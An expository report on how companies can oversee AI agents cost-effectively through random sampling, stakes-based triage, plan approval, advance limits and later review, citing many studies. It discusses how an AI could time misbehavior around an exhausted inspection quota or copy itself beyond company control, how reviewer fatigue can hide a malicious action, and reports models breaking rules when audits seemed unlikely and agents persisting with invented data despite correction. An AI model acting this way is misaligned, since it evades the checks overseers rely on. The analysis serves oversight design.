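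A fixed number of inspections has another weakness if the violator can count them. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows that an inspector who publicly commits to a suitable random schedule deters all violations while any inspections remain. Once they run out, the violator breaks the rules in every remaining period in which it benefits from doing so. An AI that knew reviewers had used up their daily quota of 720 plans could likewise act unchecked until midnight. The company can avoid this by giving each plan an independent 1% chance of review.

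The commitment matters because an inspector who finds nothing is tempted to stop looking. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, model this with one AI that does the work and another that decides whether to audit it. Heavier penalties encourage the first AI to behave, but audits then rarely find anything, so the second has less reason to audit. At the model's equilibrium, raising the penalty lowers the audit rate and leaves the rate of misbehavior unchanged. The researchers therefore adjust the rewards for both AIs during training, which cut the false or unfounded output of a small coding system by as much as 52%.

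### Why a small risk might not deter an AI

A penalty for an AI usually means a change to its weights during training. An announced fine can deter people who have never paid one, but a system that learns only by trial and error has to be caught before a penalty can deter it. With a 1% sample, it collects the reward for 99 violations, on average, before reviewers first catch one. Under the formula, the gains and penalties balance out over time, but only after those violations have happened.

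Current language models can also respond to penalties they read about, though not always usefully. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models choose a supplier for a company. A regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the instructions stated the rule without mentioning enforcement, ten of the models obeyed it every time.

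Okamoto and colleagues then also told the models that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Five models still always obeyed, but Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4's to 48%. Breaking the rule saved exactly as much as the fine, so it saved money on average unless an audit was certain. The models that broke the rule arguably calculated correctly. The company would have paid the fine, not the model, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would respond to a threat against itself. But it suggests that telling an AI about a 1% inspection rate could make it behave worse than telling it only the rule.

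Other evidence is harder to interpret. In an experiment described in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), players chose how many tokens to contribute and could punish each other. The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens but slightly lowered those of AI agents. But the agents tended to punish the players who contributed most, so giving less might have been sensible.

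Even an AI that responds perfectly to penalties will ignore them if one success puts it beyond the company's reach. If an AI copies itself to computers that the company doesn't control, the company can't retrain or shut down the copy. Sampling can deter this plan only through the chance of catching it beforehand. Suppose success is worth a million to the AI, while the worst penalty the company can impose is still 99. The formula then requires a sampling rate of 99.99%.

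Von Stengel gives the example of a country that steals nuclear material a little at a time, where the last theft is worth the most because it completes a bomb. In his model, the best inspection schedule stays the same throughout only if the penalty for each theft grows in proportion to its reward. Nobody can promise a large enough penalty for the last theft, because the country would then have a nuclear weapon.

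A 1% sample would miss the AI's escape plan 99% of the time, and there may be no second attempt to learn from. A company can use sampling to measure and correct faults that it can tolerate seeing repeatedly. If a plan could do irreversible harm the first time, the company has to question it before it runs, so it needs a way to recognize such plans.

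## Questioning only high-stakes actions

Most plans would do little damage even if they went wrong. If a company could pick out the few that might do a lot, its reviewers could question only those and let the rest go ahead. This selection, called triage, determines how much work reviewers have and which harmful plans they never see.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a plan has a probability *p* of causing a loss of *L* dollars. Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. A reviewer who would catch the harm with probability *d* reduces this to (1 − *d*)*pL*, which saves *dpL* on average. If the review costs *c*, it is worth doing when

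*d* × *p* × *L* > *c*

A reviewer who earns $60 an hour and spends 30 seconds on a plan costs $0.50. With a 90% chance of catching the harm and a 1 in 10,000 chance that there is any, the review pays if the loss would be more than 0.50 / (0.9 × 0.0001), or about $5,600. Other assumptions move this figure a long way:

| Reviewer | Cost of a review | Chance of catching the harm | Chance of harm | Review pays above a loss of |
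|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful person | $0.50 | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | $5,600 |
| Person as inattentive as Anthropic's testers | $0.50 | 13.6% | 1 in 10,000 | $37,000 |
| Careful person, riskier plan | $0.50 | 90% | 1 in 100 | $56 |
| Software | $0.001 | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | $11 |

Software that can ask a question for a tenth of a cent should question nearly every plan, while people should question only plans that could cost thousands of dollars or are unusually likely to go wrong. A 50-cent review is worthwhile for a $50 order with a 5% chance of being wasted, but not for a $1 million payment with a one in a billion chance of being lost.

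Extra questions should also save more money than they cost, on average. Suppose seven more questions raise the chance of catching the harm from 90% to 95%. They take 70 seconds, which costs about $1.17. For a plan with a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, they are worth asking only if the loss would exceed about $233,000.

The full cost of a review includes the good plans that reviewers block by mistake. If reviewers wrongly block 1% of plans and each mistake costs $20, a review costs $0.70 and the break-even loss rises to about $7,800. When reviewers are scarce, it makes sense to rank plans by *dpL* per second of review and start with the highest. A company that would bear only part of the loss has a reason to set its threshold even higher.

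Weighing the cost of a review against the expected damage doesn't help with the worst outcomes, because the probabilities that matter are too small for anyone to estimate. If a plan could cause a trillion dollars of damage, a review is worth its cost even when the chance of harm is one in a trillion. It is more sensible to keep a list of actions that reviewers always question, such as an AI copying itself to computers outside the company.

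### Finding out what is at stake

To use the rule, a company needs to know *p* and *L* before it decides whether to question a plan. But both depend on what the plan would lead to, which is what questioning is meant to find out. A command to delete a folder looks the same whether the folder holds temporary files or the only copy of a hospital's records. So the company has to ask the reporter about every plan to find the ones worth questioning.

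Because of this circularity, the company can't reduce the number of plans it asks about. It can still reduce the number that people review, because software can ask the first question and pass on only the plans with worrying answers. Under the earlier assumption about compute, asking one question about stakes adds 1% to the cost of planning.

The software should ask how likely the plan is to change anything worth more than $5,600, or to change anything irreversibly. This is more useful than asking for the worst thing that could happen, because the answer to that will nearly always be something terrible and very unlikely. The question should cover changes the company wants as well as losses. Most high-stakes plans are fine, but a person may have to check them. For example, paying a supplier $2 million is a good plan if the company owes the money, and a person may have to judge whether it does.

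Triage also relies on the predictor to flag dangerous plans, so a dangerous plan the predictor misses never reaches a person who might have recognized the danger.

A company could skip the question for low-stakes actions if the type of action determined how much was at stake. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that revise their work as they go, treats a task's reversibility as fixed by the agent's tools and known before the work begins. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tried sorting 536 real tools by reversibility into five classes, from tools that change nothing to tools whose effects nobody can reverse.

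They found that the tool used often doesn't determine whether an action can be undone. A change can be undone exactly only if there is a full record of the earlier state, someone has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. An action that is easy to undo at first may become hard to undo within hours. Undoing an action can also do damage. In one of their experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased the edits that somebody else had made since.

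Sorting by tool also sends a lot of work to people. When Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs, the agents would have had to stop for approval on 1,904 of 8,761 calls, or 22%. The classes are also open to dispute. One of the two researchers rated a selection of the tools with an AI's help, and only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the original list. Nearly all the others put the tool in a less reversible class. Neither set of ratings is known to be correct, so this doesn't measure accuracy, but a company that used the second set would escalate far more calls.

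### How well a cheap filter works

Researchers have built a filter using an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a model as the model works. Like a reporter, the probe reuses computation the model has already done, but it produces only a score. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on artificial messages that another model had labeled as high-stakes or low-stakes, then tested the probes on six different datasets, including medical notes and conversations involving tool use.

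On average, the probes scored a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one more than 91% of the time. They did about as well as medium-sized language models that read the same text, and used roughly a millionth of the compute.

Those results look less impressive when high-stakes cases are rare. At a threshold where 1% of low-stakes conversations raised a false alarm, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. If 30 of the company's 3,000 plans an hour are high-stakes, a probe with the same accuracy would flag 13 of them, miss 17, and also flag about 30 low-stakes plans.

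Lowering a probe's threshold catches more high-stakes cases but also raises more false alarms, so McKenzie and colleagues recommend using probes as a first filter. In their experiments, a larger model then checked the cases where the probe was least certain. The combination often matched the results of using the larger model alone, at a third to a half of the cost.

Ordinary work may be harder to sort than the test data, because the researchers had removed ambiguous conversations and half of those that remained were high-stakes. Single words could also mislead a probe. One probe classified a question about carrying a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency". But the probes improved markedly after training on as few as 32 examples from the setting where they would be used. A truthful reporter should do better still, because it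 would use a forecast of what the plan will do, while the probes judged how serious a conversation seemed.

### Disagreement about what counts as risky

Even with perfect forecasts, people may disagree about which plans need a review. Turan had language models play three reviewers: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Each labeled his 125 coding actions as safe, in need of approval or too dangerous to allow. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Agreement among the three was κ = 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

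Some of this disagreement came from the study's design, since Turan told the reviewers to take different attitudes and chose many of the actions because they were hard. People reviewing ordinary work might agree more. But he found that the reviewers disagreed mostly about how much risk to tolerate, which a truthful reporter can't settle. It can give the chance that a command will delete unsaved work, but somebody still has to decide whether that chance is too high.

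A company can decide which actions to escalate by assigning a penalty to each kind of mistake. Turan set a penalty of 1 for an unnecessary escalation and 50 for letting through an action that should have been blocked. With those penalties, an action is worth escalating if there is more than a 2% chance that it should be blocked. When a small language model scored the risks, the policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost all of the 125 actions, though two thirds of them did need a person's attention or a block. Turan chose the 50-to-1 ratio himself and acknowledges that a lower ratio would have led to less escalation.

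### Sending the uncertain cases to a person

A company can also sort actions by how confident the AI is. Confidence helps estimate *p*, the chance that something is wrong, but not *L*.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured in the 48 hours after a CT scan. Sixteen AI systems each gave a verdict and a percentage for how confident they were. If the confidence fell below a threshold, the case would go to a clinician, so that

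reliability = share accepted × accuracy on those + share reviewed × clinicians' accuracy

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But showing that the model and clinician together would be at least 76% reliable required sending 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases to a clinician, and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than GPT-5.4's did. The formula gives an accuracy of about 84% for Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers and 78% for GPT-5.4's.

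If the plans in the running example behaved like these cases, the difference would amount to about 2.4 reviewer-hours every hour. A more accurate planner may therefore need more reviewers than a less accurate one that gives a better warning when it is wrong.

Comparing systems at a single target is noisy, though, because each system stated only a limited number of confidence levels, so its threshold could move only in jumps. Qwen-3.7-Plus was better than any other system in the test at ranking its own answers by confidence. It still had to send 61.9% of cases for review because its nearest workable threshold overshot the target, while an equally accurate system sent 33.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five confidence levels and could meet the target only by sending every case to a clinician.

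Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would be right 90% of the time, without having any clinician review cases. This assumption caps the arrangement's reliability at 90%. When the researchers raised the target to 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to review, because a built-in safety margin of five percentage points meant the system had to reach 90%, the most the assumed clinicians could deliver. Better triage can't make a company more reliable than its reviewers on the cases they review.

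Triage decisions also add up over the course of a job. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, give a formula for what oversight costs per job:

cost = *a* × decisions + (*h* − *a*) × escalated decisions

Here *a* is the cost of a decision the agent makes alone, and *h* is the cost of a decision that goes to a person. A second version adds a penalty for each mistake the agent makes alone, so that a company can't appear to save money simply by sending fewer decisions to a person.

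They applied it to a multinational company's records of 251,734 purchases. Their rule escalated a decision to a person if the records held fewer than 50 similar situations, if a lot of money was involved, or if the next step was too hard to predict. With the limit on unpredictability set at two bits, equivalent to a choice between four equally likely steps, 72.2% of decisions could go ahead without a person, but only 49.6% of purchases could be completed without one. With a stricter limit of 1.5 bits, the figures were 53.3% and 7.1%. The share of completed purchases is the figure that matters to a company that wants work to finish overnight, because one escalation is enough to leave a job waiting until morning.

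Pal and Bhattacharya also simulated an agent that always took the most common next step. Under the stricter limit, people had to step in 3.02 times per purchase, and the agent made no mistakes in 55.6% of purchases. Under the looser limit, people stepped in 2.26 times, and 49.6% of purchases were free of agent mistakes. If an escalated decision costs $0.50 and an automatic one $0.01, the looser limit saves about 37 cents per purchase but adds six purchases with mistakes per hundred. It therefore saves money overall only if a purchase with a mistake costs less than about $6. A "mistake" means any step that differed from what the company's staff had done, and many of those may have been harmless.

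### Harms that no single action reveals

Suppose a pricing agent overcharges a customer by 40 cents in every plan it proposes. With a 90% chance of catching the error, reviewing a plan saves 36 cents on average but costs 50 cents, so under the rule no plan should be reviewed. At 3,000 plans an hour, the overcharging comes to more than $10 million a year.

The rule fails here because it counts only the harm prevented in the plan under review. If one discovery lets the company correct all later plans, the review is worth thousands of times more. This is a good reason to keep questioning a random sample of plans that look trivial.

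A series of small steps can add up to a large one. Suppose an agent gives a contractor access to one system after another, and access to the tenth lets the contractor approve their own payments. If the software asks what the tenth step changes, the agent will answer that the contractor gets access to one more system. A better question is what the contractor will be able to do afterwards.

The software can also keep a running total of expected losses across a job. If each plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $500, its expected loss is five cents, which is too little to justify a review. After 12 plans the total is 60 cents, and one review of the whole job would be worth its cost. *POLAR* (2026), a system for checking agents' tool calls, works similarly. It scores how reversible a sequence of calls is, combining a strict block with a cumulative measure of what would be lost.

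A running total for one agent can miss harm that several agents cause together. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that failures can emerge from the interactions between agents. For example, two agents might each plan to delete a different backup because the other one still exists. If the software asks about each plan separately, the reporter can truthfully answer both times that no data will be lost. The reporter can warn that the data will be lost only if the predictor takes both plans into account.

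The order of actions also matters. Opening a web page is usually harmless, but an agent that has just read confidential files could leak them through the address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi tested a guard that treats such visits as irreversible once the agent has read any data. In recordings of successful attacks, they could identify the harmful action in 29 runs, and the guard would have stopped the agent for approval at that action in all 29. A simpler rule, which required approval for every action that writes something, would have stopped it there in 18. The guard needed only nine more approvals across the 1,209 harmless runs.

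General-purpose models have been poor at noticing when harmless steps are turning into a dangerous sequence. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou et al., 2026) tested 16 of them on 1,139 simulated jobs that each ended in serious harm. In one, an agent learns that some files are labeled critical and later deletes them in bulk without confirmation. To succeed, a model had to interrupt after the first sign of danger but before the harm, and name the right kind of risk. The best model, GPT-4o, did this in 40.74% of the jobs, and newer models may do better. The models very rarely interrupted too late, but on average they interrupted before any sign of danger in 47% of the jobs, which would create a lot of unnecessary work for reviewers. Many of the smaller models were apparently reacting to alarming words, since they lost most of their ability when the researchers replaced those words with neutral ones.

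### Stakes that appear only later

A routine action can turn out to be serious because of what follows. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents recognize when they shouldn't act, gives the example of a user who wants to cancel a flight and rebook on the next one. Canceling is routine, but if the agent does it before checking the next flight for free seats, the user may end up with no flight.

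In longer jobs, the gap between an error and its effects can be much wider. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model trace the causes of 95 failed runs. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure followed after a median of another 67% of the run. In a 100-step job, that would put the error at about step 18 and the visible failure at about step 85. In 72% of the runs, the agents received evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it.

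One agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited the remaining 81 turns for a reply. Changing a display name would probably not have counted as high-stakes.

A truthful reporter could expose some of these errors at step 18, because the predictor may already have the evidence the agents ignored. But forecasting the later consequences also requires the predictor to forecast what the agent will do next, including plans the agent hasn't proposed yet. When that is too uncertain, the software can check whether the step would be hard to reverse or would give the agent new powers. Canceling the flight would then get further scrutiny even if the predictor forecast that everything would probably work out.

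### A combined scheme for 3,000 plans an hour

A company could combine triage with random sampling. Suppose 1% of its 3,000 plans an hour are high-stakes. Software asks the reporter about the stakes of every plan and flags 95% of the high-stakes ones and, by mistake, 2% of the others. A reviewer asks ten questions about each flagged plan and three about each plan in a random 1% of the rest.

| Plans that a person questions | Number per hour | Seconds each | Reviewer-hours |
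|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes plans, correctly flagged | 28.5 | 100 | 0.79 |
| Other plans, flagged by mistake | 59.4 | 100 | 1.65 |
| Random sample of the rest | 29.1 | 30 | 0.24 |
| Total | 117 | | 2.68 |

The reviewers' load falls from 25 hours to about 2.7 for every hour the agents run. If reviewers are busy 80% of the time, the company needs four on duty instead of 32. Each flagged plan also gets more than three times as many questions as before. As with automated questioning, a tenfold speed-up in the agents would cancel this reduction.

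Triage misses 1.5 high-stakes plans an hour, or 36 a day, most of them harmless. Suppose one high-stakes plan in 100 is bad and no other plan is, which gives the same seven bad plans a day as in the earlier examples. Triage then lets a bad plan through about once every three days. If reviewers catch 90% of the bad plans they see, they miss another 0.7 a day, so about one bad plan a day goes ahead.

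Questioning all 3,000 plans with the same care would let through only 0.7 bad plans a day, but people are unlikely to be that careful with so many. If they caught only 70% of the bad ones, about two a day would get through. Triage should make it easier to stay alert, because about one in 300 flagged plans is bad, compared with one in 10,000 overall. It might therefore be safer than questioning every plan, as well as much cheaper.

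All of this depends on how accurate the triage is. The first row below repeats the scheme, the second uses a more cautious threshold with invented error rates, and the last two use the detection rates that McKenzie and colleagues measured:

| Triage | High-stakes plans caught | Others flagged by mistake | Reviewer-hours per hour | High-stakes plans missed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed above | 95% | 2% | 2.7 | 1.5 |
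| More cautious | 99% | 10% | 9.3 | 0.3 |
| Best activation probe | 43% | 1% | 1.4 | 17 |
| Best language model | 55% | 1% | 1.5 | 13.5 |

The assumed figures of 95% and 2% are thus well beyond what those filters achieved, so the scheme needs a reporter that is much better at recognizing stakes. Reviewers spend most of their time on harmless plans that the software flags by mistake, so reducing false alarms would save the most time.

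Attackers can also exploit false alarms. Turan simulated an attacker who wears out the reviewer with harmless actions and hides one malicious action among them. When triage escalated 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with just 50 harmless actions. When triage escalated 26%, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100. These figures depend on the fatigue curve he assumed, but a company should expect someone to try this.

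The random sample does little to stop the high-stakes plans that triage misses, since it includes only about one of them every three days. Over a few months, though, it includes enough of them to show whether triage is missing 5% of high-stakes plans or much more.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food benefits, found a stronger effect from ordinary reviews of cases that the AI hadn't flagged. When the AI detected only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met their accuracy target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 met it by adding ordinary reviews. The combination was more vulnerable when people failed to correct an error that the AI had flagged, because those cases got no second review. A plan that a reviewer questioned and wrongly approved would also get no second review.

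### What international guidance leaves open

Matching the amount of review to the stakes is now standard advice. An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to guidance on managing AI agents that draws on the practices of the leading developers. According to the guidance, people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, so it recommends human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. It also allows companies to relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. Singapore's own framework for agents calls for human approval of high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and anything else the user has specified.

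The guidance doesn't set a threshold for any of these. One company could escalate 1% of its agents' plans and another 30%, and both could reasonably claim to follow the guidance. It also doesn't explain how to compare a likely but reversible harm with an unlikely permanent one, or limit how many high-stakes actions triage may miss. Companies can choose how much to intervene based on their own tolerance for risk, even when other people would suffer the harm.

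The advice to relax approvals for reliable agents is hardest to apply to high-stakes actions. A company that has seen an agent write thousands of good emails can expect the next one to be good, but it has almost no evidence about how the agent will handle its first transfer of a customer's money. If the agent takes a certain kind of high-stakes action ten times a year, the company would need 30 years without an error to be 95% sure that fewer than 1 in 100 go wrong, and the agent would be obsolete long before then.

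## Approving whole plans, approving in advance, and reviewing afterwards

A company can also save reviewers' time by changing how much work each approval covers and when reviewers ask their questions. In the earlier estimates, 100 agents needed 32 reviewers if each plan covered two minutes of work, but only one if each covered 80 minutes. The company has some control over how much work a plan covers. It can also have people set limits before any plan exists, or let them ask their questions after the work is done.

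### One approval for many steps

Suppose an agent needs 20 commands to move a customer's website to a new server. A reviewer who spends 10 seconds on each command spends 200 seconds, and the agent stops 20 times. If the reviewer instead asks five questions about the whole plan, the review takes 50 seconds and the agent stops once. The questions are about the plan's results, such as whether the site will go offline or any customer data will be lost. After the reviewer approves the plan, the agent runs the commands without further prompts.

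People seem less likely to approve a whole plan automatically than a single action. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, but only 3% of requests for permission to take a single action. Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign that users scrutinize plans more.

That may be true, but many rejections probably have nothing to do with danger. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user who sees a plan can approve it in several ways or tell the agent to keep planning. Someone who picks "keep planning" may just want a different folder layout. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues described planning as a negotiation, in which they asked the agent to justify its choices and made their instructions more specific after each draft. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) lets users only approve a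 plan or ask for a revision, so a user who wants any change has to send the plan back.

Plans may also deserve more rejections than single actions, because a plan can solve the wrong problem, while a request to list the files in a folder is hard to object to. The 39% shows that many users have opinions about plans, so they must be reading some of them. Researchers would have to plant dangerous plans to find out whether users notice them, as Anthropic did with commands.

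Rejections also reduce the time saved. If reviewers reject 39% of plans in every round, each approved plan needs an average of 1/0.61, or about 1.6, rounds. This raises the 50 seconds to 82, still less than half the 200 seconds for separate commands.

### When the steps drift from the plan

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error, such as a copy command that names the wrong server. A truthful reporter could reveal the error if the predictor had forecast that exact command. But agents often choose a command only after seeing the results of earlier ones.

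Circumstances can also change after approval. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that has approval to send a report to a partner. If the contact changes while the report is waiting to be sent, the approval may no longer apply.

People may not notice afterwards that an agent drifted from its plan, either. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often treated the plan as an accurate record of what the agent had done, and judged the finished work by how good the plan looked. One developer said that after 30 minutes or an hour, an agent starts doing things nobody asked for.

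Software can check for drift by querying the reporter before each step about whether the step still fits what the reviewer approved. For a more precise check, it can save the answers the reviewer relied on and repeat the five questions. If the reporter's answer changes from no customer data being lost to 200 records being lost, the software stops the agent and alerts a person.

If each answer takes 1% of the compute used to plan a step, asking five questions at every step adds 5% to the planning compute. The reviewer's time depends on how often the answers change. If they have an independent 2% chance of changing at each step, a 20-step plan finishes without interruption 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), and a 100-step plan only 13% of the time. Long plans would therefore still often have to wait for a reviewer.

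The saved answers can also show what an approval covered, which was unclear in Anthropic's "clean up the PR" example. If the user approved a plan after hearing that the project's history would stay intact, overwriting that history clearly goes beyond the approval.

Reid and colleagues recommend checking authorization at every privileged action, especially after delays, retries and handoffs between agents. This is reasonable if software does the checking, but a person doing it would face the 20 prompts again.

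### Setting limits before any plan exists

If a burglar needs 20 seconds to reach the diamond, a person has no time to question the SmartVault's plan. The owner could instead approve a range of responses in advance. For example, the owner could allow the vault to sound any alarm and lock any door, except when that would lock a person in a room. When a burglar arrives, the vault can act immediately within those limits.

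*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) calls a person in this kind of role an "approver". Before the agent starts work, the approver can set the conditions under which it should seek approval. The framework leaves open how the agent should recognize consequential actions that nobody listed.

Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, call a set of such limits a behavioral envelope. In one of their examples, a group of research agents may spend up to $1, run for three minutes and call a language model 40 times, but needs a person's approval to write a note. Software outside the agents checks each action, then allows it, blocks it, edits it or sends it to a person.

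The researchers tested a prototype on three kinds of work. In 75 ordinary runs, the agents proposed 16 actions outside their limits. In another 75 runs, the researchers showed every agent tools it had no permission to use, and the agents proposed 187 such actions. The software stopped all of them. The test shows that software can enforce limits people have written, but not that people will write good ones. A script approved every request for human review, so the test also didn't measure how well people would handle those requests.

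Questioning a limit is harder than questioning a plan. The owner can ask whether a plan will leave the diamond in place tomorrow, but for a limit the owner needs to know whether the vault could, in any situation, obey it and still lose the diamond or hurt someone. The predictor forecasts the results of a particular plan in particular circumstances, so it may have no forecast that answers this question.

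The owner could have it forecast 3,000 imagined break-ins and have software question the reporter about each. If none ends badly, the owner can be 95% confident, by the sampling formula, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 break-ins of that kind would end badly. But a real burglar will look for a way in that the owner didn't imagine. The vault can reduce this risk by also putting a few fixed questions to the reporter during the break-in, if the answers come quickly enough.

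Some limits are also hard to write as rules that software can apply. Luo and Leon-Garcia write that spending caps and lists of permitted tools are fairly easy to specify, but a ban on messages that reveal sensitive intentions requires judgement.

Even a clear limit can allow more than its author expected. If agents may refund up to $50 without asking, 3,000 refunds in an hour could total $150,000. The company also needs a limit on the total, shared by all its agents. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that has permission to buy one item and delegates the job to two others, letting each buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. The same can happen if an agent retries an order because the confirmation never arrived. Zhou and Zhang suggest that agents reserve a purchase in a shared record before making it, so that only one purchase can go ahead.

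In another of their examples, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, but the system turns this into a general permission to send mail. The user's limit never reaches the mail service, which is supposed to enforce it, so the service would also allow a message to Bob.

People also approve very broad limits when they are tired of prompts. About half of Claude Code's command-line users have written rules that approve commands in advance. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules almost as broad, such as allowing anything run through Python. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules, so either nearly all or about half of the people who wrote rules had approved practically everything.

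Prohibitions may hold up better. In Claude Code, a rule that blocks a tool applies in every mode, including the one that switches off permission prompts. A user who loses patience with the prompts and switches them off therefore keeps whatever protection those rules gave.

### Watching the agent and stepping in

A person can also let an agent work without approvals, watch what it does and stop it if something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users seem to do this more as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

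Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still oversee the agent, but have switched from approving each action to stepping in when necessary. It also mentions other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The default settings at the time required manual approval, and some users may have taken a while to change them.

The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These reasons don't suggest much concern about harm. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes a less generous view of the same results, which is that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

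Even at 9%, users leave 91% of turns alone, and the figures don't show whether they watched closely and saw nothing wrong or weren't watching. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed software practitioners, and 40.2% reported letting agents run with little active monitoring. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched agents in real time, and those who did mostly glanced at the logs.

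There isn't much time to step in, either. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests holding medium-risk actions for a short period, such as 30 seconds, so that the user can cancel them. This could work well for one person with one assistant. If a company did it for 3,000 plans an hour, about 25 plans would be waiting at any moment and a new one would arrive every 1.2 seconds. A reviewer who looked away for 30 seconds would miss the chance to cancel about 25 plans.

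A truthful reporter would make watching more useful, because software could keep asking it about the likely outcome and alert a person when that outcome got worse. The person would need to be available but wouldn't have to watch the screen constantly.

### Asking after the work is done

If people review the work an hour or a day later, the agents never have to wait for them. The reviewer asks what happened and undoes anything that went wrong. Some answers will be more certain than before the work was done, because the predictor now has the results. For example, it is easier to tell whether any customers lost access than to predict whether any will.

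Reviewing later doesn't reduce the work by itself, since three questions about each of 3,000 plans still take 25 hours. Problems may even take longer to deal with. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied found agents' code slow to understand because they hadn't written it, and whenever an agent fixed a fault, they felt they had to review all the code again in case something else had changed. A truthful reporter could save them much of that work by listing what else the fix had changed.

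The main cost of the delay is that a fault can keep doing harm until somebody finds it. The number of bad plans that agents carry out in the meantime is

bad plans = plans per hour × share with the fault × hours until discovery

Suppose a fault makes one plan in 100 overcharge a customer:

| Time until discovery | Bad plans at 3,000 plans an hour | Bad plans at 30,000 plans an hour |
|---|---|---|
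| 1 minute | 0.5 | 5 |
| 1 hour | 30 | 300 |
| 1 day | 720 | 7,200 |
| 1 week | 5,040 | 50,400 |

If agents become ten times as fast, reviewers have to find the fault in a tenth of the time to keep the damage the same.

The harm can grow faster than this when agents build on each other's mistakes. If each wrong result leads to another every eight hours on average, one mistake becomes about 20 (e³) after a day and about 400 (e⁶) after two days.

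Reid and colleagues describe a real case from mid-2025, in which four agents were organizing an event. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, Claude Sonnet, went to look for the list and created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Each searched for it for more than eight hours over four days before a person stopped them. The search wasted only the agents' own time, but it went on even though people had repeatedly told them that there was no list, so finding the mistake early was not enough to correct it.

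### What people can put back

Reviewing afterwards works best when people can reverse the effects of an agent's actions, and most of what agents do today may be reversible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls, made by agents its customers had built, were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

Suppose each of the 3,000 plans an hour contains 20 actions. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, the agents take 480 of those an hour. If a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each one beforehand, the company needs four people reviewing at any time instead of 25, and it can review the other actions afterwards. But if the irreversible actions are spread independently across the plans, about 15% of plans contain at least one and have to stop for a person to review them.

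The 0.8% figure could be too low for many companies. Claude estimated it by judging individual calls in context, and Anthropic couldn't always tell what happened afterwards. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering, where programmers routinely keep old versions of their work. The share would presumably be higher for agents that mostly deal with customers or move money.

The tools that agents can use are less reassuring. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools and judged that 333 changed nothing. They put 115 of the other 203 in the least reversible class. These classifications are provisional and don't measure how often agents use each tool, but they suggest that the share of irreversible actions could rise a lot as agents take on other kinds of work.

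One way to prepare for mistakes is to pair each action with another that reverses it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses this approach and requires explicit authorization for actions that can't be reversed, such as sending an email. If several agents have been working on the same data, undoing one agent's work may affect the others.

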